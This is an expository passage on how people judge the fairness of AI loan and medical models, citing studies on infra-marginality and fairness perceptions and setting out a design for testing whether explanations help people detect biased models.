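Some people who call an unequal model fair may know about the inequality and think it is justified. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, for example, the researchers imitated historically biased data by assigning genders to the loan records so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. The AI's predictions matched those rates, so it was unfair when judged by approval rates, but someone who believed the records might call it accurate.

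Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose risk of default is below 25%, whether they are men or women. If a larger share of women than men have a risk far above the limit, the approval rates will differ, and usually the error rates too, although the bank treats any two people with the same risk alike. This can happen because the rates are averages that include people far from the limit, which is called the margin. A difference in these rates may still be unfair, because the risk estimates may themselves reflect past discrimination.

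Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, investigated how people judge such differences. They told 85 participants about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much training data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

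| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both groups at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each group at its own level | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the groups equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it significantly above the average-level system and usually above the system that was 88% accurate for everyone, though the evidence for the second comparison is weaker.

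Participants' ratings also depended on which group had less training data. When the group with less data had the lower accuracy, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When the group with more data had the lower accuracy, participants preferred to keep the gap in accuracy. A shortage of data can't explain that gap, so they may have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in that group.

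It is odd that people would consider 88% for one group and 78% for the other fairer than 88% for everyone, since the equal system helps the second group and harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have found the equal system unrealistic, or picked the option that repeated the numbers in the question.

The participants were not typical of the public. The researchers recruited them through a university's computing department, student residences and data science groups. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish and 109 more failed the quality checks. Of the remaining 85, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The study included no explanations, and it measured fairness by accuracy, not by approval rates or equalized odds. But it shows that a low rating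 for an equal system, or a high rating for an unequal one, can reflect a different idea of fairness rather than a mistake.

### How to test trust in a model's fairness

A test should include at least one model known to be fair by the stated measure and one known to be unfair, with similar accuracy and identical presentation. Kaufman and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to this. Adding a model that discriminates through a proxy would be better still, since Goyal and colleagues found that people miss this kind of bias. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should also check that the explanations are equally faithful for each group.

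They can then score detection and false alarms separately. Suppose two explanations produce these results (the figures are invented):

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| People who call the unfair model unfair (detection) | 80% | 60% |
| People who call the fair model unfair (false alarms) | 60% | 20% |
| Difference | 20 points | 40 points |

A study with only the unfair model would favour A, but B is much better at helping people tell the fair model from the unfair one. To have an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage, the researchers would need about 160 people in each of the four groups, or 640 in total. Which explanation is better may still depend on whether false alarms or missed unfair models do more harm. A regulator who screens models for closer inspection might accept A's false alarms to miss fewer unfair models.

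Participants should also give reasons, which the researchers can code like interview answers. Someone may call the bar exam model unfair because they think computers should not judge people, without noticing that it fails only Black men. The researchers could therefore count a detection only if the reason is correct, and report the other answers separately.

Before the test, it would help to ask participants whether they consider it acceptable for a model to use sex or race, and whether equal approval rates matter more to them than equal error rates. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake a disagreement about values for a failure to understand the explanation. With a loan model, they should also ask whether participants would expect to get a loan themselves, because in Kaufman and colleagues' study, this expectation was strongly associated with trust.

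Finally, researchers should ask the model's users to make some decisions with its advice, and compare how often those users approve each group. In the gender version of Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the attributions helped participants recognise the bias, so they would have seemed successful if only fairness ratings had been measured. But those participants had accepted fewer women than participants who saw no attributions.
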